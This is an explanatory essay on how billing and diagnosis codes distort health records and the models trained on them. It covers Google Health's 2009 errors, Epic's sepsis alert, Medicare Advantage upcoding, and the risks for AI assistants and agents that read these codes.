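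People disagreed about who was responsible. Halamka at first blamed something other than Google. A reader of deBronkart's personal blog, where he had reposted *Imagine someone had been managing your data, and then you looked* (2009), put most of the blame on Google for presenting claims as a medical record when people in health care finance knew better. Sands, in a comment on Halamka's first post, held the developers on both sides responsible. He wanted them to explain when, why and from what source each item came, and to offer patients support so that the two sides could not just blame each other. Sands seems right, because the hospital knew where the codes came from and labeled them "Diagnoses", and Google wrote a drug checker that treated undated entries as current.

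### The case for keeping the codes

Some readers thought the hospital had overcorrected. One commenter on *Lessons Learned from e-Patient Dave* objected that ICD codes are not only for billing, and that the standard formats for exchanging records also allow them for clinical problems. Even if one hospital stops sending its billing codes, other hospitals and insurers will keep producing records full of them. The commenter proposed marking each code with its purpose, so that a receiving program could distinguish a billed diagnosis from a problem listed by a clinician.

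Another commenter argued that more than 80% of Americans at the time had no electronic medical record, so claims were the only way to see their care across several doctors. Lyle Berkowitz, a physician, described a project from his residency that ranked each patient's codes by how often and how recently they had appeared. High blood pressure, coded 24 times, ranked at the top, and low potassium, coded once five years earlier, at the bottom. Cardiologists who saw the lists found them about 80% accurate. Ranking would have put deBronkart's potassium entry, and probably his aneurysm, near the bottom, but it would do the same to a serious condition coded only once, and about a fifth of the entries would still be wrong.

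Gunther Eysenbach, a researcher in online health, called the removal paternalistic and wanted to leave the data up with warnings so that patients could correct it. deBronkart partly agreed, replying that he wanted to see his billing records but did not want anyone to read them as clinical history. In his June testimony he asked for patients to have access to their claims, because an insurer could use a wrong code to refuse coverage. He had also requested his file from MIB, a databank that insurers share, and found that the source of an entry eventually disappears while the entry remains.

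Stopping the feed was a sensible emergency measure, and it worked well for deBronkart because Sands kept his problem list up to date. For a patient whose list nobody maintains, the same change removes false entries but leaves out real conditions, and the review by Nair and colleagues found that neglected lists are common. Marking the codes is slower, because senders and receivers have to agree on the marks, but it would have kept the information without giving a false impression.

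### Assistants that import records in 2026

Google closed Google Health in 2012. Several companies now offer AI assistants that do a similar job and also answer questions about the records.

OpenAI opened Health in ChatGPT to adult users across the United States on July 23, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), users can connect records from US hospital systems, the clinic chain One Medical and the testing company Function Health, along with data from Apple's health app. Microsoft's *About Copilot Health* describes a similar service, in preview for US subscribers, which finds records through HealthEx, a company whose network includes more than 50,000 provider organizations. Anthropic also lets paying US users connect Claude to health records through HealthEx.

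These connections mainly bring in clinical records. The tools in Anthropic's *HealthEx* listing retrieve conditions, medications, allergies, laboratory results and several other kinds of data, and none is specifically for claims. That avoids the exact mistake of 2009, but a listed condition may still not be a clinician's considered judgment, because hospital records also include visit diagnoses, some of which a doctor added only to justify a test.

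Claims can reach the same assistants by another route. According to Flexpa, a company that sells apps a connection to health data, a federal rule called CMS-9115 requires some insurers to offer a "Patient Access API", a standard connection through which an app can download a patient's claims with the patient's consent. The rule covers Medicare Advantage (private plans that replace standard Medicare), Medicaid and plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace, but not insurance through an employer. Humana tells members in its *Privacy FAQ* that it shares their data with outside apps only at their request, and that an app can pass the data on to their current doctor. With Flexpa's *Health records for agents*, a service still in testing, a patient can link these records to Claude or ChatGPT and ask, "What are my recent claims?"

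The government finalized a later rule, CMS-0057-F, in January 2024. Starting in January 2027, it also requires the same kinds of insurers to let doctors in their networks retrieve their patients' claims, without the payment details. A diagnosis that another clinic put on a bill could then appear in a doctor's own system without the patient doing anything.

Hospital billing data is also becoming easier to extract. John Lee, an emergency physician, reports in *The Feed* (2026) that Josh Mandel of Microsoft Research gave a coding agent one patient's full export from Epic, a widely used hospital record system. The agent wrote programs that reproduced about 90% of what Epic's standard connection provides. It then converted the billing data, which that connection leaves out, into the same standard format as the clinical records.

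### What users can see and correct

OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic do not mention, on the pages explaining these features, any label that shows whether a diagnosis came from a claim, a visit or a problem list. The standard format for such records has a field for part of this information. The apps might still show the source, but users have no promise that they will.

OpenAI relies on the patient to catch errors. According to its help page *Health in ChatGPT*, users review their conditions when they first connect, and can confirm one, mark it as no longer current or add one that is missing. The company also advises them to check important details against the original source. This is an improvement on Google Health, and it would probably have caught all the false entries in deBronkart's list, since a patient would know whether he had had brain metastases. Patient review works less well for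 a silent disease such as early kidney failure, where a patient may delete a correct diagnosis because no doctor ever mentioned it. In the 2009 discussion, the surgeon Joseph Sucher wrote that many patients lack the education to check their records, and that a system that depends on them could end up blaming them for what they missed.

ChatGPT also cannot change the hospital's record, so a patient who removes a false aneurysm diagnosis from ChatGPT will have to remove it again in the next app.

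A mistaken condition can now affect more than one web page. At launch, ChatGPT asked for permission before it used connected records in a reply. Since September 2026, new connections have followed the user's general plugin setting, which allows "low-risk actions" unless the user changes it. ChatGPT can then draw on the records in any conversation, even to suggest a restaurant that suits an allergy, and a user who asks about dinner may not notice that an old code shaped the answer. Amazon's assistant can also manage prescription renewals, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reports. deBronkart saw the potassium alarm and knew at once that it was out of date. If an assistant that manages renewals held one back because of the same undated code, he might not find out until his blood pressure pills ran out.

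## Sepsis codes as the training target for a hospital alert

deBronkart could compare the list in Google Health with his own memory and spot the aneurysm he never had. Nobody can do that with codes that a developer has used to train a model, because users get only a risk score and never see the old diagnoses behind it. The best-documented case is an alert for sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Hundreds of US hospitals installed the alert, and its developer had used billing codes to decide which past patients counted as having sepsis.

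### A diagnosis without a decisive test

Doctors have to treat sepsis before they can be sure of it, because early treatment saves lives and no single test confirms the diagnosis. Rhee, Dantes and colleagues found in *Incidence and Trends of Sepsis in US Hospitals* (2017) that only 17.2% of patients who met clinical criteria for sepsis had bacteria in their blood cultures. A doctor has to judge whether the patient has an infection, and then whether the infection is causing any harm to the kidneys or lungs.

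The definition of sepsis has also changed. Under the older one, a patient had sepsis if an infection came with signs of inflammation throughout the body, such as fever and a racing heart, and "severe sepsis" if organs were failing too. In 2016 an international panel published Sepsis-3, which requires organ damage for any diagnosis of sepsis. Doctors vary widely in how well they know the definitions and how they apply them. Coders follow what the doctor wrote, so two patients with the same fever and urinary infection can leave the hospital with different codes.

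A 2022 meta-analysis of ICD-10 sepsis codes found 13 studies, only one of them American. The codes had a pooled sensitivity of 35% and a specificity of 98%. The sensitivity comes from only five studies and the specificity from three, and the reviewers rated their certainty in both figures as low. Sensitivity in individual studies ranged from 2.2% to 71.9%. The median positive predictive value was 72%.

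Estimates of sepsis cases depend heavily on which codes are counted. *Comparing the validity of different ICD coding abstraction strategies* tested several rules on German claims. Counting only explicit sepsis codes underestimated the total by a factor of up to 3.5. Counting any patient with one code for an infection and another for organ failure overestimated severe cases by a factor of 2.7.

Coded patients also tend to be the sickest. In another German chart review, *Understanding the biases to sepsis surveillance and quality assurance*, 27.8% of patients with severe sepsis died in the hospital, compared with 41.9% of those who had the code. A model trained on such codes gets few examples of the milder or earlier cases that an alert is supposed to catch.

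### Two trends from the same hospitals

Rhee and colleagues wanted to know whether sepsis was becoming more common in the United States, as insurance claims suggested. They collected records from 409 hospitals and counted sepsis in two ways. First, they counted patients with discharge codes for severe sepsis or septic shock. Then, without using those codes, they counted patients who had, at about the same time, a blood culture, at least four days of new antibiotics (fewer if the patient died or moved to another facility first) and a sign of failing organs, such as being on a ventilator or a doubled result on a kidney blood test.

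The trends cover 7.8 million admissions from 2009 to 2014.

| Change per year | Clinical data | Sepsis codes |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases | +0.6% | +10.3% |
| Deaths in the hospital among sepsis patients | −3.3% | −7.0% |
| Deaths in the hospital or discharges to hospice | −1.3% | −4.5% |

Over five years, sepsis rose by about 63% when measured by codes and by about 3% when measured by clinical data, which is indistinguishable from no change. Most of the apparent epidemic in the claims, and most of the apparent large improvement in treatment, came from a change in coding. Among patients who met the clinical criteria, the share with an explicit sepsis code rose from 24.9% to 30.5%.

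That increase explains less than half of the growth in coded cases. The rest presumably came from patients who had the code but did not meet the criteria. Many of them were probably less ill, so adding them would also make the death rate fall faster. Rhee and colleagues credit campaigns to improve awareness, documentation and coding, and warn that payment rules can change what hospitals code.

Physicians read 510 charts without knowing which patients either method had flagged. The clinical criteria had a sensitivity of 69.7% and a PPV of 70.4%, against 32.3% and 75.2% for the codes. The clinical criteria found about twice as many true cases, but about three in ten of the patients they flagged did not have sepsis, compared with about one in four for the codes. The clinical criteria's main advantage for measuring trends was that the rule stayed the same from year to year.

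Even under a fixed rule, the measured rate of sepsis can drift if doctors order more tests. When Rhee and colleagues added a blood test for lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen, to their criteria, sepsis appeared to grow by 3.5% a year, probably because doctors were ordering the test more often. Rhee and colleagues had expected this and left lactate out of their main analysis.

The direction of the error varies. *Population Sepsis Incidence, Mortality, and Trends in Hong Kong* found that sepsis rose by 2.8% a year between 2009 and 2018 according to clinical data, but fell by 4.0% a year according to explicit codes. No single correction factor would work in both places. If a developer trains a model on codes from one period and sells it in another, the codes it was trained to predict no longer mean the same thing.

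### How the codes got into the alert

Epic Systems, which makes the record software in many US hospitals, released its sepsis model in 2018. Every 15 minutes the model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and the hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. Epic built the model from about 405,000 patient encounters (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*) at three health systems between 2013 and 2015 (Healthcare Innovation, *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021).

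To train a model like this, a developer needs to know whether each past patient had sepsis and, if so, when it began. Epic counted a stay as sepsis if the hospital had billed it as sepsis. Billing codes don't record when sepsis began, so Epic used the time when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. As Karandeep Singh, a physician at the University of Michigan, explains in the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, this meant Epic had trained the model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognized, at the time they recognized it, even though clinicians miss some cases.

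In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Singh, Andrew Wong and others tested the alert on 38,455 stays at Michigan's own hospital. They left out alerts that came after a clinician had intervened. They measured the AUC, the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

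The alert fired in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. When it fired, the patient had sepsis 12% of the time. It found only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time, the group an early warning is meant to help.

Epic disputed the study and argued that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses better, according to Jercich. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more patients, and it cannot improve the AUC, which covers every threshold. Singh thought the two sides differed over what counts as sepsis and when it starts, and he did not accuse Epic of a mistake in its analysis. He thought a definition taken from billing codes alone was not the one that matters to patients. The Michigan definition also used codes, counting both patients who met federal surveillance criteria and patients who had a diagnosis code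 along with signs of inflammation and organ failure.

In a later University of Michigan study, the model did no better than chance when it was given only data from before patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis, according to the university's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Much of its apparent accuracy had come from doctors' suspicions, which appear in the record as orders for tests and treatment.

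### Predicting who will get the code

About 60 of every 1,000 admissions involve sepsis, at the rate Rhee and colleagues found. Given the pooled accuracy of ICD-10 codes, 21 of those 60 patients get a sepsis code, and so do about 19 of the 940 without sepsis. A developer who trains an alert on the codes therefore has about 40 sepsis examples, nearly half of them wrong, and labels the other 39 sepsis patients as not having it.

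If *x* stands for everything in the record that the model can use, the model learns to estimate

P(code | x) = s(x) × P(sepsis | x) + f(x) × (1 − P(sepsis | x)).

Here s(x) is the share of such patients with sepsis who get the code, and f(x) is the share without sepsis who get it anyway. A doctor wants to know P(sepsis | x), but the training data also reflect s and f, which depend on people and institutions. A patient is more likely to get the code if the doctor orders the tests, if the doctor writes "sepsis" in the note, and if the hospital has a reason to make sure the word is there.

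This can put patients in the wrong order. Suppose one patient has a 30% chance of sepsis in a hospital that codes 30% of its cases, and another has a 20% chance in a hospital that codes 60%. If there are no false codes, the model's estimates are 9% for the first patient and 12% for the second.

The developer also won't notice the problem by testing the model on more codes from the same hospitals. Those codes contain the same errors, so a model that has learned a hospital's billing habits will look accurate.

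### What changed in the second version

Epic released a new model in 2022. Its developers used a Sepsis-3 definition, as Tuttle, Maas and colleagues note in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), and replaced a simple weighted formula with a large set of decision trees. Hospitals can now tune the model on their own past patients.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the systems, and the old version's from 0.65 to 0.84. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one. Epic changed the target, the algorithm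 and the tuning together, so nobody can tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from dropping the billing codes.

The new version also depends less on doctors' suspicions. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, its AUC fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

The clinical label still requires a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody suspected counts as not having it. An alert could also prompt the orders that later count as sepsis, which would make the alert appear correct. Wong and colleagues checked for this and found that sepsis rates at the four systems had not changed after the switch.

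The alert's measured accuracy also depends on how its scores are evaluated. Tuttle and colleagues ran the untuned version silently at three hospitals in the Boston area. The usual method, which takes each patient's highest score, gave an AUC of 0.86. Judging the scores hour by hour, which is closer to what a ward nurse experiences, gave an AUC of 0.62 and about 24 false alerts for every true one. Wong and colleagues got better hourly AUCs with tuned versions, from 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within the next 12 hours.

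Hospitals have been slow to replace the model Epic trained on billing codes. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organizations were still using it, while 95 organizations with 731 hospitals used the new version.

### Models trained on whole coded histories

Newer models try to predict a patient's whole medical future. They work much like language models, but with a patient's record in place of a text and each diagnosis, drug or test in place of a word. They learn which event tends to come next. To estimate the risk of a particular event, they generate many possible futures for one patient and count how many contain it. If 9 of 60 simulated futures include an asthma code, the predicted risk is 15%.

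*Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* introduced Delphi-2M in 2025, a model trained on the disease histories of 400,000 UK Biobank volunteers. It predicts the rates of more than 1,000 diseases about as well as models built for a single disease, and it still worked on data from 1.9 million Danes without retraining. Its developers also found that its training data had introduced biases.

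Epic's Comet models are much larger. In *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) trained them on the records of 118 million adults in Cosmos, a pool of records without names from hospitals that use Epic's software. The input includes ICD-10-CM diagnoses, billed procedures, laboratory results and drug orders, but no clinical notes, so it leaves out whether a clinician wrote that a diagnosis was "probable". On 78 tasks, Comet generally matched or beat models built for each one.

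Waxler and colleagues write that Comet is subject to errors in documentation and clinical practice, and that outcomes defined by codes do not always match what happened to the patient. For example, when they tested whether the largest model could tell nine joint and immune diseases apart in the year before each patient's diagnosis, it flagged most patients for osteoarthritis at some point, whatever disease they turned out to have. They think this is partly because osteoarthritis is common and partly because doctors often record it early and imprecisely.

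For many other diseases, the model flagged more than a quarter of patients weeks before the diagnosis. Waxler and colleagues say they cannot tell whether it flagged them before doctors suspected the disease or picked up signs that doctors were already investigating it, the same uncertainty that undermined the first sepsis alert.

Timing is a problem here too, because Cosmos stores only the date of a diagnosis. The developers placed diagnoses at the start of each visit, often ahead of the tests that led to them. In the evaluations of early diagnosis, they kept the answer out of the input by cutting off the record before the visit at which the disease first appeared. But when Comet predicted the length of a hospital stay, its input included the stay's main diagnosis, which a doctor may have settled on only later. Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues (2026) removed that diagnosis from the input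 in *Curiosity-0826-4B*, the report on Epic's newest model.

Curiosity also predicts new asthma in children. A child counts as having the disease if a qualifying code appears at two outpatient visits or at one emergency or hospital visit. This definition includes a wheezing toddler whom a hurried emergency room doctor coded as asthmatic once, but misses a child with asthma whose doctor only ever codes "cough". The AUC ranged from 0.74 to 0.79, depending on age. Nagarathnam and colleagues caution that such outcomes vary in how well they match clinical events, and that several gaps remain before routine clinical use.

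So far Epic has opened the models to researchers at organizations that contribute to Cosmos. If a hospital later lets an agent call one as a tool, the agent will get back a result such as "15% risk of asthma within two years". This means a 15% chance that certain codes will appear in the record within two years, but the agent has no reason to read it that way unless the tool's designers say so.

### When a noisy label is good enough

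Code-trained models can still be useful, and the equation above shows when. If coding is equally reliable for every patient, s and f are constants, and the estimate becomes

P(code | x) = f + (s − f) × P(sepsis | x).

As long as s is larger than f, the score rises with the true risk, so the model ranks patients in the right order however many cases the coders miss. With the pooled figures for sepsis, a patient with a true risk of 50% would score 18.5%, and one with a true risk of 10% would score 5.3%. A hospital with ten spare monitors could reasonably give them to the ten patients with the highest scores.

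Some evidence suggests that models trained on billing codes can also predict clinical outcomes. Epic's first sepsis model was trained this way, and at one of the four systems it still reached an AUC of 0.84 against the clinical definition. The Cosmos models also do well on outcomes that no coder decides. Curiosity's AUC for recorded deaths was between 0.82 and 0.94, and its error in predicting cholesterol and blood sugar results was 18% to 46% lower than its predecessor's. Clinical definitions, deaths and lab results are better tests of a code-trained model than more billing codes.

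The argument fails where coding is uneven, as it usually is. The same sepsis model scored only 0.65 at its worst site, although differences between patients may explain part of that. Uneven coding completely reversed the order with the Finnish incontinence code.

A model can rank patients perfectly by risk and still get the risks wrong. An agent told to act on any risk above 25% would ignore the patient with a true risk of 50% and a score of 18.5%. At the 12% PPV that the Michigan team measured, an alert justifies an action only if the benefit to a patient with sepsis is more than about seven times the harm to one without it. Asking a nurse to check on the patient easily meets that condition. An agent that ordered antibiotics after every alert would treat about seven patients without sepsis for each one who had it.

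## Medicare Advantage diagnoses that raise an insurer's payment

Payment rules may be one reason why sepsis codes grew so much faster in US hospitals than sepsis itself. The effect of money is easier to study in Medicare Advantage, because the government publishes a weight for each group of diagnoses and anyone can work out what a code is worth. Medicare Advantage plans are private, and 55% of eligible people belonged to one in 2025. Medicare pays the insurer a monthly amount for each member, and more for members whose recorded diagnoses predict higher costs, a method called risk adjustment.

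Medicare pays Medicare Advantage insurers more for sicker members because insurers would otherwise lose money on them and have reason to avoid them. As a result, insurers earn more when they record an illness, whether or not they treat it. Doctors in traditional Medicare are mostly paid by the service, so an extra diagnosis on a bill seldom increases their pay.

### One member's payment, step by step

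Each year the insurer collects the diagnosis codes from a member's care. A code counts toward payment only if it comes from a face-to-face visit and the medical record supports it. Software sorts the codes into groups of related conditions, some of which carry a weight. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) adds those weights to a weight for the member's age and sex.

CMS then divides the sum by a normalization factor, which cancels the general rise in traditional Medicare's scores and keeps their average at 1. It also cuts that number by 5.9%, the smallest cut the law allows, because private insurers record more diagnoses than traditional Medicare does. The result is the member's risk score, which Medicare multiplies by a base rate.

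In this example, a 72-year-old woman lives at home, has diabetes and is not on Medicaid. Someone working for her insurer reads her old charts, finds a mention of atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes) and adds the code. The weights below come from CMS's *2024 Rate Announcement* (2023). CMS's *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates* (2026) keeps those weights for 2027 and supplies the two corrections. The base rate is the $1,297.74 a month that CMS expects the average patient in traditional Medicare to cost in 2027. Real rates vary with the county and the insurer's bid.

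| | Diabetes only | Diabetes and atrial fibrillation |
|---|---|---|
| Woman aged 70–74 | 0.395 | 0.395 |
| Diabetes | 0.166 | 0.166 |
| Atrial fibrillation | none | 0.299 |
| Sum | 0.561 | 0.860 |
| Divided by 1.079 | 0.520 | 0.797 |
| Less 5.9% (the risk score) | 0.489 | 0.750 |
| Payment per month | $635 | $973 |

The added code is worth almost $340 a month, or about $4,060 a year, which is fairly typical. *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), the yearly report from MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, gives an average of about $3,400 a year for the 20 most common groups of conditions. The payment is the same whether the woman takes a drug for her heart or doesn't know about the diagnosis. Diagnoses from 2026 set the payment for 2027, so the insurer has to record the condition again every year to keep getting the extra money.

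CMS has changed the payment weights for diagnoses where insurers' coding looked suspicious. Insurers used to receive more for diabetes with complications. Private plans reported uncomplicated diabetes less often than traditional Medicare did and complications far more often, so CMS gave all three diabetes groups the same weight. It also dropped angina, a type of chest pain, from the payment model because the most intensive coders had reported it 2.5 times as often as traditional Medicare. The old angina codes are still in members' histories, and an agent reading one can't tell that it was recorded when the code raised payments.

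### Measuring the effect of payment

Geruso and Layton looked at the average score across a whole county, because higher scores in private plans could simply mean that sicker people join them. If a county's healthiest residents leave traditional Medicare for private plans, the average score in each group changes, but the county's average stays the same because the same people live there. If the county's average rises as private plans gain members, and declining health does not explain the rise, then private plans must be recording more for the same people.

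*Upcoding* (Geruso and Layton, 2020) found that people in private plans had risk scores 6% to 16% higher than they would have had in traditional Medicare. The gap was larger where insurers and doctors were more closely integrated. That fits the incentives, since the insurer receives the extra payment but depends on doctors to record the diagnoses.

MedPAC uses a simpler method that covers the whole country. It compares members of private plans with people in traditional Medicare of the same age, sex, Medicaid eligibility and institutional status (such as living in a nursing home). It assumes the two groups are equally healthy on average and attributes any remaining difference in scores to coding. By this measure, private plans' scores were 17% too high in 2023 and 14% in 2024. MedPAC projects a drop to 10% in 2026, mainly because CMS has finished phasing in the current weights. After the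 5.9% cut, scores are still about 4% too high (1.10 × 0.941 = 1.035), which costs Medicare a projected $22 billion in 2026.

The estimate's weak point is its assumption that the groups being compared are equally healthy. MedPAC added other characteristics to the comparison, and the overall estimate barely changed. It also finds that people who join private plans tend to cost less than their scores predict, which would be unexpected if these plans had attracted unusually sick people.

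Insurers reject the estimate. Buck (2026), in *MedPAC*, a memo for the industry group Better Medicare Alliance, cites an analysis by CMS leaders that puts the difference at only 1.5% to 2%. AHIP, the insurers' trade association, noted in *CMS Effectively Rebuts MedPAC Estimates on Coding Intensity in Medicare* (2025) that CMS is allowed to cut scores by more than the legal minimum and had chosen not to. CMS kept the minimum again for 2027, saying its own analysis had found it sufficient. Fiedler (2026), in a letter to CMS, sided with MedPAC and wrote that coding continues to inflate payments. The size of the gap is disputed, but even the insurers' preferred figure implies that private plans record more diagnoses.

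For anyone who reads the codes, the differences between insurers matter more than the average. Among the ten largest insurers in 2024, coding intensity ranged from about 8% below traditional Medicare to about 20% above it. If an agent ranks patients from several insurers by risk score and offers nurse visits to those at the top, it will favor members of the plans that code most intensively over equally sick members of other plans.

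### Diagnoses that appear once and lead to nothing

Insurers have two main tools for finding extra diagnoses. One is the health risk assessment, in which a health professional asks a member about illnesses, medicines and daily life, either at a yearly checkup or on a home visit that the insurer arranges. The other is the chart review, in which the insurer has someone reread medical records for diagnoses that the doctor did not report. Both can find real disease, in which case one would expect to see some care for it afterward.

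For *Medicare Advantage* (2024), the Office of Inspector General of the US health department (HHS OIG) searched insurers' 2022 records for diagnoses that appeared only on an assessment, or on a chart review based on one. The records showed no other visits, procedures, tests or supplies for these conditions. The diagnoses brought insurers an estimated $7.5 billion in 2023. Home assessments and the chart reviews based on them produced $4.2 billion of that, according to the Star Tribune's *UnitedHealth Group tops list of Medicare Advantage insurers receiving billions*.

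An earlier study by the same office found $2.6 billion in such payments, based on diagnoses from 2016. Becker's Hospital Review's *OIG* reports that home assessments generated 80% of that sum. Twenty insurers collected millions of dollars for members whose only recorded service that year was a home assessment.

MedPAC's count is broader because it includes every chart review, whether or not it followed an assessment.

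| Diagnosis groups recorded in 2022 | Health risk assessments | Chart reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Total found | 17.1 million | 33.2 million |
| Found nowhere else that year | 5.7 million | 9.0 million |
| Payment in 2023 for those found nowhere else | $15 billion | $24 billion |

MedPAC estimates the combined effect at about $34 billion, roughly half of all the extra coding it measured for 2023. About 80% of the assessment money came from yearly checkups and the rest from home visits, so a rule against only home visits would leave most of that money in place.

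Neither count proves that the diagnoses were false. A stable condition may not need a visit every year. MedPAC also warns that insurers' records of care are incomplete, so some treatment may not have been recorded. But these explanations can hardly account for a member with a serious, active disease having no recorded test, drug or appointment for it.

### Does traditional Medicare miss illnesses?

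Insurers argue that the comparison is unfair because traditional Medicare under-records illness. Doctors there do leave some diagnoses unreported, as MedPAC acknowledges, but more complete records do not make the payments correct.

Suppose 1,000 people in traditional Medicare would each cost $10,000 a year, but 200 of them have a disease that adds $4,000. Their doctors record the diagnosis code for only 100 of the 200. In the data CMS uses to set the weights, the 100 people with the code cost $14,000 each. The other 900 cost $10,444 on average, because 100 of them have the disease but not the code. CMS therefore sets a base payment of $10,444 and adds $3,556 for the code.

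If an insurer enrolls an identical group of 1,000 people and records all 200 cases, it receives 1,000 × $10,444 plus 200 × $3,556, or about $11.16 million. That is 3.3% more than these people would have cost in traditional Medicare. Medicare overpays even though every code is true, because the weights are right only for an insurer that misses as many cases as traditional Medicare does.

The evidence is mixed on whether the extra codes are true, which matters for an agent that acts on them. MedPAC describes a study by Oseran and colleagues that used laboratory results and medical records. After adjusting for age and sex, it found that diabetes was more common in private plans, but obesity, high blood pressure, high cholesterol and chronic kidney disease were not. Another study found that private plans reported obesity 96% more often than traditional Medicare did, and moderate kidney disease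 56% more often. MedPAC sees this as a reason to worry about the insurers' codes, but it could equally mean that traditional Medicare misses many cases. Doctors in several countries leave much of their patients' kidney disease uncoded, so the insurers' reply is probably right about a good share of the kidney codes.

A working paper by Meyers and colleagues, also cited in MedPAC's report, is stronger evidence against the reply. They followed members whose family doctors joined corporate practices that earn more when patients' risk scores rise. The scores rose by 25% within two years and by 35% within five. The members used no more care than before, and risk scores calculated from their prescriptions did not rise. If the new owners had been uncovering neglected illness, some of it should have led to drugs or appointments.

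Audits give more direct evidence, though it is old. They compare the codes an insurer submitted with the medical records. Of 90 audits completed between 2011 and 2013, 71 found that Medicare had overpaid on balance, and 23 found overpayments of at least $1,000 per member. Audits catch only codes the chart doesn't support, so they miss a doctor's mistaken diagnosis if it is recorded there.

Companies also defend home assessments as good medicine. A spokesperson quoted in *Medicare Advantage plans made $7.5B from 'questionable' assessments in 2023* (Becker's Payer) said the visits identify and prompt follow-up care for the vast majority of patients. That may be true of most visits, but the Inspector General's $7.5 billion comes only from diagnoses for which the records show no such care.

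### What the government did in 2026

On January 14, 2026, affiliates of Kaiser Permanente, which runs both health plans and medical groups, agreed to pay $556 million to settle claims that they had submitted invalid diagnosis codes. The Department of Justice's *Kaiser Permanente Affiliates Pay $556M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations* describes the alleged scheme, which ran from 2009 to 2018. Kaiser allegedly searched patients' histories for diagnoses it had not yet submitted for payment, then sent its doctors "queries" urging them to add these to the notes of past visits, often months and sometimes more than a year afterward. The department also alleged that many of the diagnoses had nothing to do with the visit, and that Kaiser set targets for doctors and clinics, tied bonuses to them, and ignored warnings from its own physicians and auditors.

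The government estimated that Kaiser Permanente's alleged conduct led to about half a million added diagnoses and around $1 billion in extra payments, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Kaiser Permanente to pay $556M to settle Medicare Advantage fraud claims*. Kaiser did not admit liability, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

If the allegations are accurate, even an agent that reads the notes could be misled. Coders ordinarily query a doctor to clear up an unclear record, but the alleged queries started from a diagnosis that would raise the insurer's payment and asked the doctor to add a sentence supporting it. An agent that distrusted such a code and opened the visit note would find the diagnosis there, in the doctor's own entry. To notice a problem, it would have to compare the date of the entry with the date of the visit, or look for a related test result or prescription.

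In February 2026 the Inspector General issued guidance that names two practices of this kind: AI-generated prompts for diagnoses, and chart reviews that add codes but never remove them. Suppose a set of charts has 100 true diagnoses missing from the codes and 100 false codes. A reviewer who looks only for missing diagnoses can correctly add all 100, which makes the codes more complete but leaves all 100 false ones in place. MedPAC reports that several lawsuits accuse insurers of such one-way reviews, and that some insurers and their contractors already use AI to pick out the charts most likely to bring in money.

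Insurers can submit the results of a chart review with or without a link to a particular visit. In April, CMS issued a payment rule under which diagnoses from unlinked chart reviews will no longer count toward the risk score, starting in 2027. CMS had tried to match 88.8 million unlinked records, submitted in 2023, to visits by the same member with the same provider within three days, and found no match for about 85% of them. CMS believes that most of these records should have been reported as visits or could be linked to an existing one.

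Most commenters opposed the proposal. Some pointed out that an insurer cannot easily link a diagnosis to a visit under a previous insurer. CMS accepted this and made an exception for members who switch between Medicare Advantage insurers, but not for people who arrive from traditional Medicare. CMS's *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement* (2026), a fact sheet, estimates that the exclusion lowers payments by 1.53%, compared with 1.78% without the exception. The 1.53% reduction is roughly $8 billion, or about a third of the money that MedPAC traced to chart reviews for 2023, so most chart-review diagnoses will probably still raise payments.

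The final rule also continues to allow diagnoses from home assessments, although some commenters wanted CMS to exclude them when no treatment followed. Another commenter warned that insurers could simply turn unlinked records into linked ones. CMS replied that it was trying to protect the integrity of the data and was not aiming for a particular effect on scores.

Insurers can still submit unlinked diagnoses, but CMS will ignore them when it calculates payment. The codes will stay in the insurers' files, and software that reads those files, including AI agents, will treat them like any others unless its designers also exclude them.

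### A gap in care or a wrong code

Suppose an agent opens the 72-year-old woman's file and finds a code for atrial fibrillation but no heart tracing, blood thinner or appointment with a heart specialist. Its next step depends on the job its designers gave it.

Many insurers and clinics search their records for "gaps in care", meaning treatments that guidelines recommend but patients have not received. An agent doing this search would see a woman at risk of a stroke who is missing a standard drug, and might message her, book a cardiology visit or ask her doctor to prescribe a blood thinner. An agent that checks payments would take the missing drug as a sign that she doesn't have the diagnosed condition, and might delete the code. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Payments Generated by Health Risk Assessments for 2023* raises both possibilities about such diagnoses, that care is poorly coordinated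 or that the diagnoses are not valid.

Missing treatment can greatly reduce the chance that a code is right, as some invented figures show. Suppose 1,000 members have the code for atrial fibrillation and 850 of them have the condition, a PPV of 85%. Of those 850, one in ten goes a year without any care for it, which is 85 people. Of the 150 who don't have it, nine in ten get no care for it, which is 135 people. An agent that looks for untreated members will find these 220 people, and only 85 of them, or 39%, have atrial fibrillation. A designer who checked the code's accuracy only across all members with the code would miss that it is wrong for most of the members the agent selects.

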